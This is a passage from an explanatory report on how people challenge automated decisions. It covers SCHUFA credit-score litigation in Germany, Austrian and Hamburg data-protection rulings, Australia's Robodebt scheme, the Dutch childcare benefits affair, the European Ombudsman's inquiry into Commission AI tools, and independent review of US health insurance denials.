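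The Court also held that a company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court. That body, not the company, weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Like the ombudsman who reads a bank's secret fraud rules, it can examine material that the complainant never sees.

After receiving both answers, the Wiesbaden court ruled against the authority in the EasyCredit case on 19 November 2025. TeamBank had requested its special scorecard for every application, and the court reasoned that this would be pointless unless the scorecard carried real weight, even though TeamBank also considered income and debts. The court therefore held that Article 22 applied and that SCHUFA's general answer was inadequate.

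According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must tell her which data it used, rank them by influence and explain why they help to predict repayment. It must also describe how changes in the data would have changed the score, state whether her neighbourhood affected it, and explain why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk. It does not have to disclose its formula, its coefficients or the make-up of its comparison groups. The judges gave little weight to SCHUFA's claim of secrecy because in April 2025 the company had announced a new score that consumers would be able to calculate themselves.

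The woman had sued the authority, so the court did not order SCHUFA to do anything. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce in another German state, the court obliged the authority to act against SCHUFA but let it choose how. The court allowed appeals to the higher administrative court or directly to the Federal Administrative Court.

Seven years and one month had passed since her complaint. For most of that time the case was awaiting a court decision, and the EU court alone took more than two years. Some of the delay arose because the law was unsettled and needed a first ruling, and later complainants will not face that part of it. But the judgment gave her only the prospect of learning why a lender had refused to lend her €5,000 in 2018.

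### Suing the bureau directly

Borrowers can also sue a credit bureau in the civil courts without going through the data protection authority. Many Germans did so after the 2023 ruling, and the courts disagreed about how much a claimant had to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* contrasts two regional court rulings. The Bamberg court treated the score as clearly decisive and awarded €1,000 in damages. The Bayreuth court presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA proved otherwise, and awarded €3,000. SCHUFA said it would appeal. Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg rejected any general presumption and dismissed claims for lack of specific evidence.

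On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned judgments by the higher regional court in Dresden that had ordered SCHUFA to give four people more information about their scores. The Federal Court held that a credit bureau owes a person an explanation of a score only if the person shows that the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences.

It has become easier to show that a SCHUFA score was decisive. According to *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse 2026), a refused applicant at first has to show only that SCHUFA sent her score to a company and that the company made an adverse decision soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. She can normally establish both facts from her refusal letter and SCHUFA's record of who received her data, without access to the lender's internal rules.

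SCHUFA won the appeal, but it may still have to explain its scores in more detail. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that, where the right to an explanation exists, the answers SCHUFA gave the four claimants in 2023 are inadequate. They contained the scores, the rating levels and the types of data used. The Dresden court now has to decide whether the four have that right and how much detail SCHUFA must give them.

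### SCHUFA's new score

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA replaced its consumer scoring model, which used about 250 criteria, with one that uses twelve published criteria. These include payment problems, the age of a person's oldest credit card and recent credit enquiries. Scores run from 0 to 999 points and are the same for every industry. Previously, SCHUFA gave banks, phone companies and online shops separate scores that differed from the one it showed consumers. People can look up their data and score in a free online account.

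Huertas gives the points for payment problems, which show how the new design helps people contest a score. A person with no payment problems on file gets 264 points for that criterion. A person who has just settled an overdue debt gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. Someone whose file wrongly shows a just-settled default can work out that the mistake lowers her score by 164 points now and will lower it by 112 in two years. SCHUFA gives no score while a payment problem remains unsettled.

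SCHUFA stated four principles for the model: explainability, transparency, fairness and the ability of consumers to influence their score. It also cited changes in borrowing since it introduced the previous version in 2016, such as the spread of very small loans and of price comparison sites. The new model counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, so shopping around for a loan lowers the score by fewer points. SCHUFA presented the greater openness as its own choice, but Huertas reports that commentators thought the EU rulings had left it little choice.

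The dates are consistent with the 2023 ruling playing a substantial role and the later judgments a smaller one. Corporate customers could test the new score from April 2025, less than two months after the Court of Justice had defined an adequate explanation, so SCHUFA must have started work on it earlier. The Wiesbaden judgment came later, and the judges used the planned reform as an argument against SCHUFA. Legal pressure better explains why SCHUFA made the score more open than why it reduced the number of criteria, since it could have kept all 250 and written better letters. But explaining 250 factors to rejected applicants would have been expensive, and a simple points table avoids most of that work.

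If the litigation did cause the reform, one complaint helped to change the scoring of roughly 68 million people, a far larger effect than the authority's decision could have had for the complainant. The change is gradual, and only about a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's industry scores had switched by March 2026. Banks need their supervisor's approval before they can switch. Both models will remain available until the end of 2028, so lenders can keep using the old scores to refuse people until then.

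### People whose scores fell

SCHUFA expected 83 percent of consumers to stay in the same score class under the new model, 9 percent to move up and 8 percent to move down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". If those shares hold for all 68 million people on file, more than five million dropped a class without changing their behaviour.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the national federation of Germany's consumer advice centres (vzbv), analysed cases that people brought to the centres between March and May 2026. Some reported that their rating had fallen from "excellent" to "acceptable". A man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts scored 695. A 22-year-old complained that the model penalised him for the short histories that anyone his age has. Others lost points because they had moved house, or had changed bank or phone company to save money.

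The federation's cases show what a complaint to SCHUFA can look like from the customer's side. The federation selected striking cases and states that they do not show how common such problems are. One man received no reply to a letter. Another wanted SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address, and SCHUFA asked him for an official certificate that he would have had to pay for. A third asked for a review of his score and was told that it was correct and that SCHUFA could not change it.

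That last reply may well have been accurate. A published points table lets people check whether SCHUFA applied its rule to the right facts, but it does not help someone whose score is misleading even though every entry and sum is correct. The man with €300,000 in savings seems to be in this position, since SCHUFA's file contains contracts and payment problems but not bank balances. A data protection authority can ask whether SCHUFA may lawfully use a criterion, but it has no obvious basis for ruling that the criterion should be worth 40 points instead of 60. The federation wants lawmakers to create a hardship procedure that would consider individual circumstances.

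### Faster decisions in Austria and Hamburg

Other complainants got results much sooner. The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft automatically refused a man as a customer after an automated check by the credit bureau KSV1870. Nobody had told him about the check. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) complained on his behalf, and the Austrian authority decided the complaint in September 2025, about a year later.

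The authority found that KSV1870 had broken the ban on automated decisions, and prohibited it from running such checks with the man's data unless he consents. It also reprimanded both companies for their lack of transparency and ordered them to explain their decisions. This was more than the German applicant obtained in seven years. But noyb, which represented the man and is not a neutral source, expected the companies to appeal. The prohibition covers only his data, and the order did not give him an energy contract.

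The Austrian authority could act quickly partly because the German case had already settled the main legal point. But Austrian proceedings can take years once they reach the courts. In June 2026, Austria's supreme administrative court annulled a lower court's ruling on an unrelated request for data, in a case that stemmed from a July 2021 complaint (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

In 2025 the Hamburg authority instead fined a financial company €492,000 because its software had rejected several credit card applications from people with good credit ratings and the company had not adequately explained the refusals when the applicants asked. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated and improved its procedures. Unlike an order in one person's favour, a fine gives every lender in the city a reason to prepare proper explanations. The applicants gained little directly, because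 the money goes to the state.

| Case | Complaint or request | Main result | Contract for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA (Hesse) | October 2018 | November 2025: court obliges the authority to act on the missing explanation | No |
| KSV1870 (Austria) | About September 2024 | September 2025: ban on automated checks of one person, and an order to explain | No |
| Financial company (Hamburg) | Several customers' requests | 2025: fine of €492,000 | No |

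### How many complaints authorities can handle

Data protection authorities receive very few complaints relative to the number of automated decisions. SCHUFA answers about 320,000 credit enquiries a day, according to PPC Land. If 0.1 percent of them led to a wrong refusal, that would be 320 wrong refusals a day, or about 17,900 in eight weeks. The French authority, the CNIL, received 17,772 complaints on all subjects in the whole of 2024. The Irish authority, which supervises many large American technology companies, received 11,091 new cases that year and resolved 10,510.

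The UK's financial ombudsman received about twelve times as many complaints in 2025/26 as the French authority did in 2024, although the ombudsman covers a single industry and the two countries are similar in size. An ombudsman can offer customers money, which an authority cannot, and firms must tell dissatisfied customers that the ombudsman exists. Its income from case fees also rises with the number of complaints. An authority with a fixed public budget has to spread the same staff over more cases while also running its own investigations.

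These totals also do not show how many people complain about automated decisions, or how often they are right. When asked in a parliamentary question how many entries in credit bureaus' files were wrong or unlawful, the German federal government replied that it had no information and referred to the state authorities (Deutscher Bundestag, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*, 2026).

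Small numbers of complaints would matter less if authorities used each one to examine the whole system, as their powers allow. In 2018, the Hessian authority could have inspected the EasyCredit scorecard and every refusal that followed from it without another complainant, but it treated the matter as one customer's request for information.

### Changes to the law

The 2023 ruling treated many credit scores as unlawful, so German credit bureaus needed a firm legal basis for scoring. The Bundestag provided one on 17 April 2026 with a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, due to apply from November 2026. The section uses the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law and permits scores on stricter conditions. It lists the kinds of data that bureaus may use and adds duties to inform people. According to vzbv, people will still enforce their rights through the GDPR. It also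 questions whether the new section reliably covers every external score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR's rules on automated decisions as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The existing Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The draft rewrote the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. It also allowed a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. Lenders would find it easier to justify automatic refusals, though applicants would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

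Another part of the draft could affect complaints more, because it would let an organisation reject an access request as abusive if the person was using the right for purposes other than protecting her data. Someone who wants her score explained so that she can dispute a loan refusal might then have to defend her motives before she received an answer. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

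The UK, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has already made a similar change. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds available for other uses of data. The near-prohibition remains mainly for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must still inform the person, let her comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if she asks. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a lender cannot avoid these duties by having an employee click "confirm".

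The Act also requires organisations to provide a way to complain about their use of data and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. The woman whose bank counted a repaid loan can therefore complain about the data to the bank and then to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, while the financial ombudsman considers whether the bank treated her fairly. She may find it harder to pursue the credit bureau over the decision itself, because British courts may take account of EU rulings made after 2020 but do not have to follow them. C-634/21 therefore does not settle whether a British bureau makes the decision when a lender relies on its score.

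## Public ombudsmen in the Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefits affairs

People affected by a government department's automated decision can often complain to a public ombudsman, who investigates whether officials have treated them properly. A public ombudsman can usually only recommend a remedy, whereas tribunals, courts and the UK's financial ombudsman can order one. Australia and the Netherlands had public ombudsmen as well as bodies that could order remedies, yet in each country a public authority spent years demanding money that people did not owe.

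### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, operated the system. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law.

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients report those earnings as they go. Employers give the tax office figures for a whole year or a whole job. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Robodebt system divided the annual figure equally among the year's fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported. If the share was larger, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they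 failed to show this, it demanded repayment.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in a full-time job from July to December, at A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then goes back to university, earns nothing for the other half of the year, claims a benefit and correctly reports zero income. The system divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above the first A$100 (a simplified version of the real income test), the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. A 10 percent recovery fee raises the bill to A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

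Averaging could also favour a recipient. If someone drew the benefit only during the 13 working fortnights and hid all her pay, the system would count only half of it.

Robodebt was simple automation with no machine learning, and anyone could check the sum by hand. The department knew early on that the results were unreliable. In 2014 its own analysis showed that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. That report came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that finished in July 2023. Before Robodebt, staff seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence of a steady income.

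Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reported that the department had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand and expected to make 783,000 "interventions" in 2016–17 under the automated system. It saved most of the work by no longer asking employers for pay records. Recipients had to find the records themselves, going as far back as 2010–11, although the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep theirs for only two years.

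### Internal review

Recipients who disputed a debt first asked the department to review it. One complainant, Ms D, had worked casually for three employers. She had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter them online, and the system calculated that she owed A$2,203.24. She requested a reassessment on 3 November 2016. By her account, she received a text message at 2 am the next day saying that the department had reviewed and confirmed the debt. She handed in her payslips and asked again, and this time an employee recalculated the debt from her actual earnings.

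Glenn described her case and four others in which the department reduced the debt.

| Complainant | First demand (A$) | After reassessment (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ms D | 2,203.24 | 332.21 |
| Mr S | 3,777.43 | 0 |
| Ms H | 5,874.53 | 0 |
| Ms G | 2,914.20 | 610.07 |
| Ms B | 1,441.64 | 267.51 |
| Total | 16,211.04 | 1,209.79 |

The five debts together fell by more than 92 percent. Glenn chose them as illustrations from the cases of people who had complained, so they do not measure the average error.

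Internal review could therefore correct a debt, but only for someone who persisted and still had evidence. Ms H had left her job in November 2010, and her old employer had since changed hands several times. A reviewer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. The department then mistakenly told her that she didn't need to do anything more, and eight days later a debt collector demanded the full amount. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, it told her that this was her responsibility.

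The reviewers treated each wrong debt as a case of one person's missing paperwork and did not address the averaging rule. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the Royal Commission she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

### Tribunal rulings that stopped at one case

That ruling came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a department's decision with its own binding one. Welfare recipients could appeal to it for free. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, set aside a debt based on averaged income. He held that annual pay data alone could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He directed the department to recalculate from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

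A departmental lawyer examined the decision and found no legal error that affected it and no grounds for appeal. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging income in other people's cases. More similar rulings followed.

Few people outside the department could know about the tribunal's rulings against Robodebt, because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier welfare decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. After another adverse ruling in May 2018, the Department of Social Services dropped an appeal. An internal legal note had pointed out that the appeal would expose the question of legality and undermine the "whole approach". The Royal Commission also found that the Department of Human Services had breached its duties as a litigant by not telling the tribunal about the earlier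 decisions. Each new applicant had to argue the case from scratch, even though the government had already lost on the same point.

The department argued that tribunal members did not all agree, so it could prefer its own reading of the law. The argument had some merit, because a first-tier ruling decides one case and does not bind other members. But a department that disagrees with a ruling can appeal. The Federal Court of Australia judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) concluded that the government could have avoided so much hardship by heeding the tribunal or by taking the disagreement to a court.

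A more recent dispute shows why it helps to have both options. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on income apportionment, a different method of assigning earnings to fortnights, and the Department of Social Services said it would keep its own interpretation when reviewing old debts. In June 2026 the High Court unanimously accepted the department's reading of the law (Department of Social Services, *Income apportionment following High Court decision*, 2026). If departments had to apply every tribunal ruling to everyone at once, they would sometimes spread a mistake. Robodebt lacked a quick route from the first adverse ruling to a court that could settle the question for all the debts.

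The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance welfare decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, and that the departments bring them to senior officials' attention. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four federal agencies used tribunal results. None had published an agency-wide commitment to learn from them, and some left the cases mainly to their in-house lawyers. The Ombudsman asked agencies to report overturn rates, settlements and trends to senior executives every quarter. Settlements matter because an agency that settles its weakest cases never receives a ruling on them. The new tribunal, which opened in October 2024, can also escalate potential test cases.

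### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, had a better chance than the tribunal of dealing with the whole system. The office received 241 complaints about the automated debts between November 2016 and January 2017, and opened an investigation on its own initiative on 10 January. Richard Glenn was acting Ombudsman until April. The office could compel officials to answer questions and refer a point of law to the tribunal, but it could not order the department to stop.

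Glenn published his report in April 2017. He criticised the unclear letters from the Department of Human Services (DHS), the missing telephone number for its compliance team and the burden on people who had to find old payslips. He was satisfied that the debts were correct "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, the student's A$2,860 debt counts as correct until she answers the letter. Glenn also learned that the department had never modelled how many debts were too high or too low, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample. The department agreed to all eight of his recommendations.

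He did not address whether averaging was lawful. The department had paused the system in January and resumed it after the report.

Officials withheld information from the Ombudsman about whether Robodebt was lawful. In 2014 a lawyer in the Department of Social Services had advised that debts calculated from averaged income might be inconsistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission's findings on what followed were in a sealed chapter, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes. At a meeting on 16 January 2017 Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, did not mention the 2014 advice to the Ombudsman's staff. The department later supplied it with new advice supporting the scheme, which a lawyer had written under pressure. It falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that officials had since changed how averaging would work. It withheld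 the instructions for the 2014 advice, which would have shown that this was untrue.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used as evidence in criminal proceedings.

The Royal Commission also blamed the Ombudsman's office. The gaps in the department's answers were obvious, and the office could have compelled officials to explain them. It didn't obtain its own legal advice or refer the question to the tribunal, and it dropped a passage on legality from its draft. Department of Human Services officials treated the report's wording as negotiable, and there was no evidence that anyone at the office had told them otherwise. Glenn told the Royal Commission that he had doubted the department's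 legal advice and should have taken the matter to the tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023).

According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because the scheme's defenders could use it to deflect criticism. When an outside report corrects a department's letters but leaves its method alone, the department can present the report as evidence that the whole scheme is sound. As late as April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that the department had made "significant progress" on the eight recommendations, which was probably true even though the debts were still unlawful.

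Australia's privacy regulator, its counterpart to Europe's data protection authorities, did not stop the scheme either. It carried out three relevant but narrow assessments. Because it chose assessments over a formal investigation, it could not compel the departments to produce records.

### The court case and the cost

The scheme ended through litigation. Deanna Amato challenged a debt of A$2,754 in the Federal Court. The department had sent its letters to her old address, added a penalty fee when she did not reply and seized her tax refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case* (2019). The government conceded, and on 27 November 2019 the court made orders agreed by both sides. According to the orders, as reported in The Canberra Times' *Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the decision-maker had no material to support the assumption that she had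 earned the same amount every fortnight.

Carney had reached much the same conclusion 32 months earlier. Amato's case had a wider effect because it took place publicly, in a court, with the support of a legal aid organisation. The government had also just received advice from its Solicitor-General that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. It later announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, cancel the existing ones and repay the money.

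Robodebt recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the government's count of victims as more than 500,000.

The victims' class action first settled in 2021, and they received about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which took the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025). The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, victims who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026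 and March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

The Australian Parliament has since passed the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024* (2024), which requires agency heads and their staff to assist the Ombudsman and widens the office's access to agency records. The law took effect on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. The duty to assist addresses the concealment of 2017, since officials can no longer treat full answers as optional. But the Ombudsman's recommendations are still not binding, and the law cannot make an Ombudsman ask agencies difficult questions.

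### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch ombudsman did ask the difficult question. Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of registered childcare, or most of it if they earn little. A branch of the tax authority pays the benefit in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. After a benefit fraud scandal in 2013, politicians demanded stricter enforcement.

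That year the tax authority began using a risk model that, unlike Robodebt, involved machine learning. It learned from past claims to score new ones, and employees checked those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the employees received no explanation of why the model had flagged a claim.

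The Dutch tax authority used a model to select which parents to check, and a separate rule determined how much they had to repay. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 percent. She receives €10,800 and should pay the other €1,200 herself, but she pays only €700. A proportional rule would calculate the benefit on the €11,500 actually paid, which gives €10,350, so she would owe €450. The tax authority held that a parent who had not paid her full share had no right to any benefit that year, and it demanded the whole €10,800, 24 times as much. It could also demand full repayment over missing paperwork.

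The Dutch tax authority classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them an affordable repayment plan. A parent with a low risk score might make the same small mistake as a flagged parent and never hear about it. The nationality indicator in the score therefore mattered a great deal, even though an employee looked at every flagged claim. An appeal about one claim would not show this pattern, because the parent and the judge saw only her file.

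### What the Dutch ombudsman found in 2017

The lower house of parliament appoints the Dutch National Ombudsman, so the tax authority has no say in the choice. In August 2017 the ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published "No power play but fair play" (title translated), a report on 232 families who had used the same childminding agency. The tax authority stopped their benefits in 2014, after an anti-fraud team had suspected the agency. The team had identified the families through the agency, not the risk model.

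Van Zutphen found that the authority had stopped the payments before establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong. It had asked parents for documents without making clear what was missing, and had taken far too long to answer their objections. He called the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended an apology and compensation.

The Dutch ombudsman was right that the tax authority should compensate the parents, but he could not make it pay. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, had also advised in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. Parents first received compensation at the end of 2019, after pressure from journalists and members of parliament and a recommendation from an advisory committee.

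The 232 families were also a small part of the problem. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. An ombudsman who investigates one group of complaints can expose a practice, but the operator can answer that the group was exceptional, and that claim can be checked only in the operator's own files.

### Courts that agreed with the tax authority

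Parents could also appeal to judges, who, unlike the ombudsman, could bind the tax authority. The highest court for these cases, a division of the Council of State, accepted for years that the law required all-or-nothing recovery of benefits and left no room to consider whether the result was proportionate. District courts mostly followed. Parents who appealed therefore usually lost, even though the courts were independent and had no financial interest in the outcome.

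The Council of State changed course on 23 October 2019, when it held that the authority could weigh the consequences for the parent and reduce the amount. In its December 2020 report, "Unprecedented Injustice", parliament's committee of inquiry criticised the courts along with ministers, officials and parliament itself. The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year the district courts and the Council of State published reviews of their own conduct. The Council's division acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long, and its chair apologised to the parents.

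Australia's tribunal interpreted the law correctly, but each ruling applied only to the person who had appealed. The Dutch court's strict interpretation applied to everyone, but it was wrong, and it stood for most of the 2010s. A system in which one ruling corrects similar cases also needs a way to correct the ruling. In the Dutch case, persistent lawyers, journalists and politicians eventually got the question reopened by showing the judges how the rule worked in practice.

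### The data protection authority's findings and fines

The Dutch data protection authority investigated the tax authority's use of personal data, which neither the ombudsman nor the courts had examined in detail. It reported in July 2020 that the benefits branch had unlawfully used nationality in the risk model and in its searches for organised fraud. The branch had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality long after it should have deleted them, and in May 2018 it still held these records for about 1.4 million people.

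The authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million in December 2021 and another of €3.7 million in April 2022. The second was for a separate list of suspected fraudsters, which named more than 270,000 people, many of whom did not know they were on it.

These findings addressed the whole system, which individual appeals had not done. But they came years after the first harm, one part of the state was fining another, and the parents received none of the money. The all-or-nothing rule was also outside the authority's remit, because a demand for €10,800 can be grossly unfair even if every use of data behind it is lawful.

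### The European Ombudsman and the Commission's use of AI

The European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative* cites the Dutch ombudsman's work among its examples on public bodies' use of algorithms. The European Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and, like national ombudsmen, can only make recommendations. In March 2024 Emily O'Reilly, who then held the post, opened an inquiry on her own initiative into how the European Commission uses AI in its decisions, and she published her conclusions on 6 December 2024.

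She asked about three tools, all still in development or procurement. The first would summarise public comments on proposed laws, and the second would help staff search the files in competition cases. The third, Complaints Handling with AI, would find sources and draft replies to the thousands of complaints a year that the Commission receives about national authorities breaking EU law. Because the Commission handles these complaints itself, a faulty tool could mislead the body people turn to for help.

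The Commission replied that its staff would stay in control. O'Reilly doubted that this was enough. An employee who repeated all of the software's reasoning would lose the time the software was meant to save, so in practice employees will check only part of it. O'Reilly suggested training staff to recognise the errors AI makes and adopting internal procedures that encourage them to depart from its suggestions. She also suggested that the Commission consider telling people when AI has helped to prepare a reply, and whether it did research or drafting.

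Much of O'Reilly's note concerns gaps in the EU's AI Act. Its strictest requirements cover only systems classed as high-risk, and she expected them to apply to the EU's own institutions in principle only from 2030. The Act's definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt.

O'Reilly answered that the older principles of good administration apply to every system, however the Act classifies it. They require officials to base decisions on complete and accurate evidence, give reasons and take full responsibility. She proposed a voluntary code of conduct that would extend some or all of the high-risk requirements to the Commission's other tools. She also encouraged the Commission to assess the effects of such tools on fundamental rights before using them, and not to rule out consulting the public.

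None of this binds the Commission. It had told her it did not have to consult outsiders about its software, and it had not yet assessed which of its systems were high-risk when she closed the inquiry.

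## Independent review of health insurance denials in the United States

An American whose health insurer refuses to pay for treatment can often get a ruling from outside doctors that the insurer has to obey, whereas neither the Australian nor the Dutch ombudsman could order the state to stop demanding money. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended this right to most private health plans. Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, has its own appeals system.

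An insurer may refuse to pay for treatment after the patient has had it, or beforehand if the plan requires the insurer's consent, known as prior authorisation. Software can contribute to either kind of refusal. It ranges from fixed rules that reject bills with missing codes to models that predict how long someone will need care. The public knows little about insurers' automated claims systems, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a non-profit organisation that researches health policy.

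### From internal appeal to external review

Suppose an insurer refuses to approve a scan because its software finds that the patient's diagnosis does not meet the insurer's criteria. She has 180 days to ask the insurer to reconsider. Someone who took no part in the first decision must review the case, and must consult a suitably trained health professional if the refusal was based on medical judgement. The insurer must answer within 30 days if she has not yet had the scan, 60 days if she has, and 72 hours if the case is urgent.

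If an insurer stands by its denial, the patient has four months to request external review by an independent review organisation, which uses doctors to reconsider the denial. This right covers decisions that involve medical judgement, such as whether a treatment is necessary or experimental. It generally does not help patients whose plan excludes the service.

The outside reviewer reads the patient's medical records, the doctor's recommendation, the clinical guidelines and the terms of the plan, and does not have to defer to the insurer. The reviewer must rule within 45 days, or within 72 hours in an urgent case. Patients with urgent cases can start the insurer's internal appeal and the external review at the same time. The insurer must provide the coverage if the patient wins, and a patient who loses may still be able to sue.

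The reviewer decides whether the patient needs the scan. This question is narrower than the UK ombudsman's test of fairness and easier to answer without the insurer's cooperation, because it depends on the patient's health and the reviewer doesn't need to know how the software works.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

In many states, the insurance regulator keeps a list of approved review organisations and assigns each case to one of them, often at random. The insurer pays for the review. Some states charge the patient a small filing fee and refund it if she wins.

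Federal rules govern self-funded plans, in which an employer pays for its workers' care and usually hires an insurer to run the plan. These plans cover most insured Americans under 65. Each plan must contract with at least three review organisations and assign cases by rotation or another unbiased method, such as random selection.

Under both systems, the review organisation must be accredited by a national body, such as the non-profit URAC. It must not have significant ties to the insurer, the patient or the doctor, and its pay must not depend on whether it upholds denials. The insurer pays for the review whoever wins, as firms do with the UK ombudsman's case fee.

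A self-funded plan picks its own review contractors and can replace one when its contract ends, whereas a British bank cannot leave the ombudsman. A review organisation that often sided with patients might fear losing the work. Rotating cases among contractors stops a plan from sending a particular case to a friendly reviewer, but it does not remove that fear. Having a state regulator assign the reviewer comes closer to removing it, because the insurer pays for a reviewer it did not choose.

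The rules go further for Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell and the government largely funds, and which cover more than half of Medicare beneficiaries. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, selects and pays the outside reviewer. An insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to that reviewer, so a patient who has appealed once gets an outside opinion even if she doesn't know external review exists.

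A faster route applies when an insurer stops paying for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after leaving hospital. The patient can appeal directly to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body under contract to CMS. She receives notice at least two days before coverage ends and can appeal until noon on the day before it ends. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) lists the later stages as reconsideration by the same organization, review by an administrative law judge, and review by the Medicare Appeals Council.

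### How many people appeal, and how many win

KFF analysed the data that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, must report to CMS. In 2024 these insurers denied about 85 million of 451 million claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19 percent. Patients appealed at least 262,982 denials, about 0.3 percent. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 percent of the appealed denials, though its published counts give 63 percent. Insurers reversed a little over a third of the appealed denials, or about 0.1 percent of all denials.

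Patients took at least 5,881 cases to external review, about 4 percent of the denials that insurers had upheld and roughly one for every 14,000 denied claims. Many denied claims would not have qualified for external review, since 25 percent of the reasons insurers gave were administrative and only 5 percent were lack of medical necessity. Even if only 5 percent of the 85 million denials were for lack of medical necessity, about one in 700 of those reached an outside reviewer. This estimate is rough because an insurer can report several reasons for one claim.

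KFF could not calculate how often external reviewers overturned denials by HealthCare.gov insurers, because CMS withholds any count below ten. A study KFF cites found that external reviewers in four states that publish their results overturned almost half of all the denials they decided, and 30 percent of those for genetic tests for cancer.

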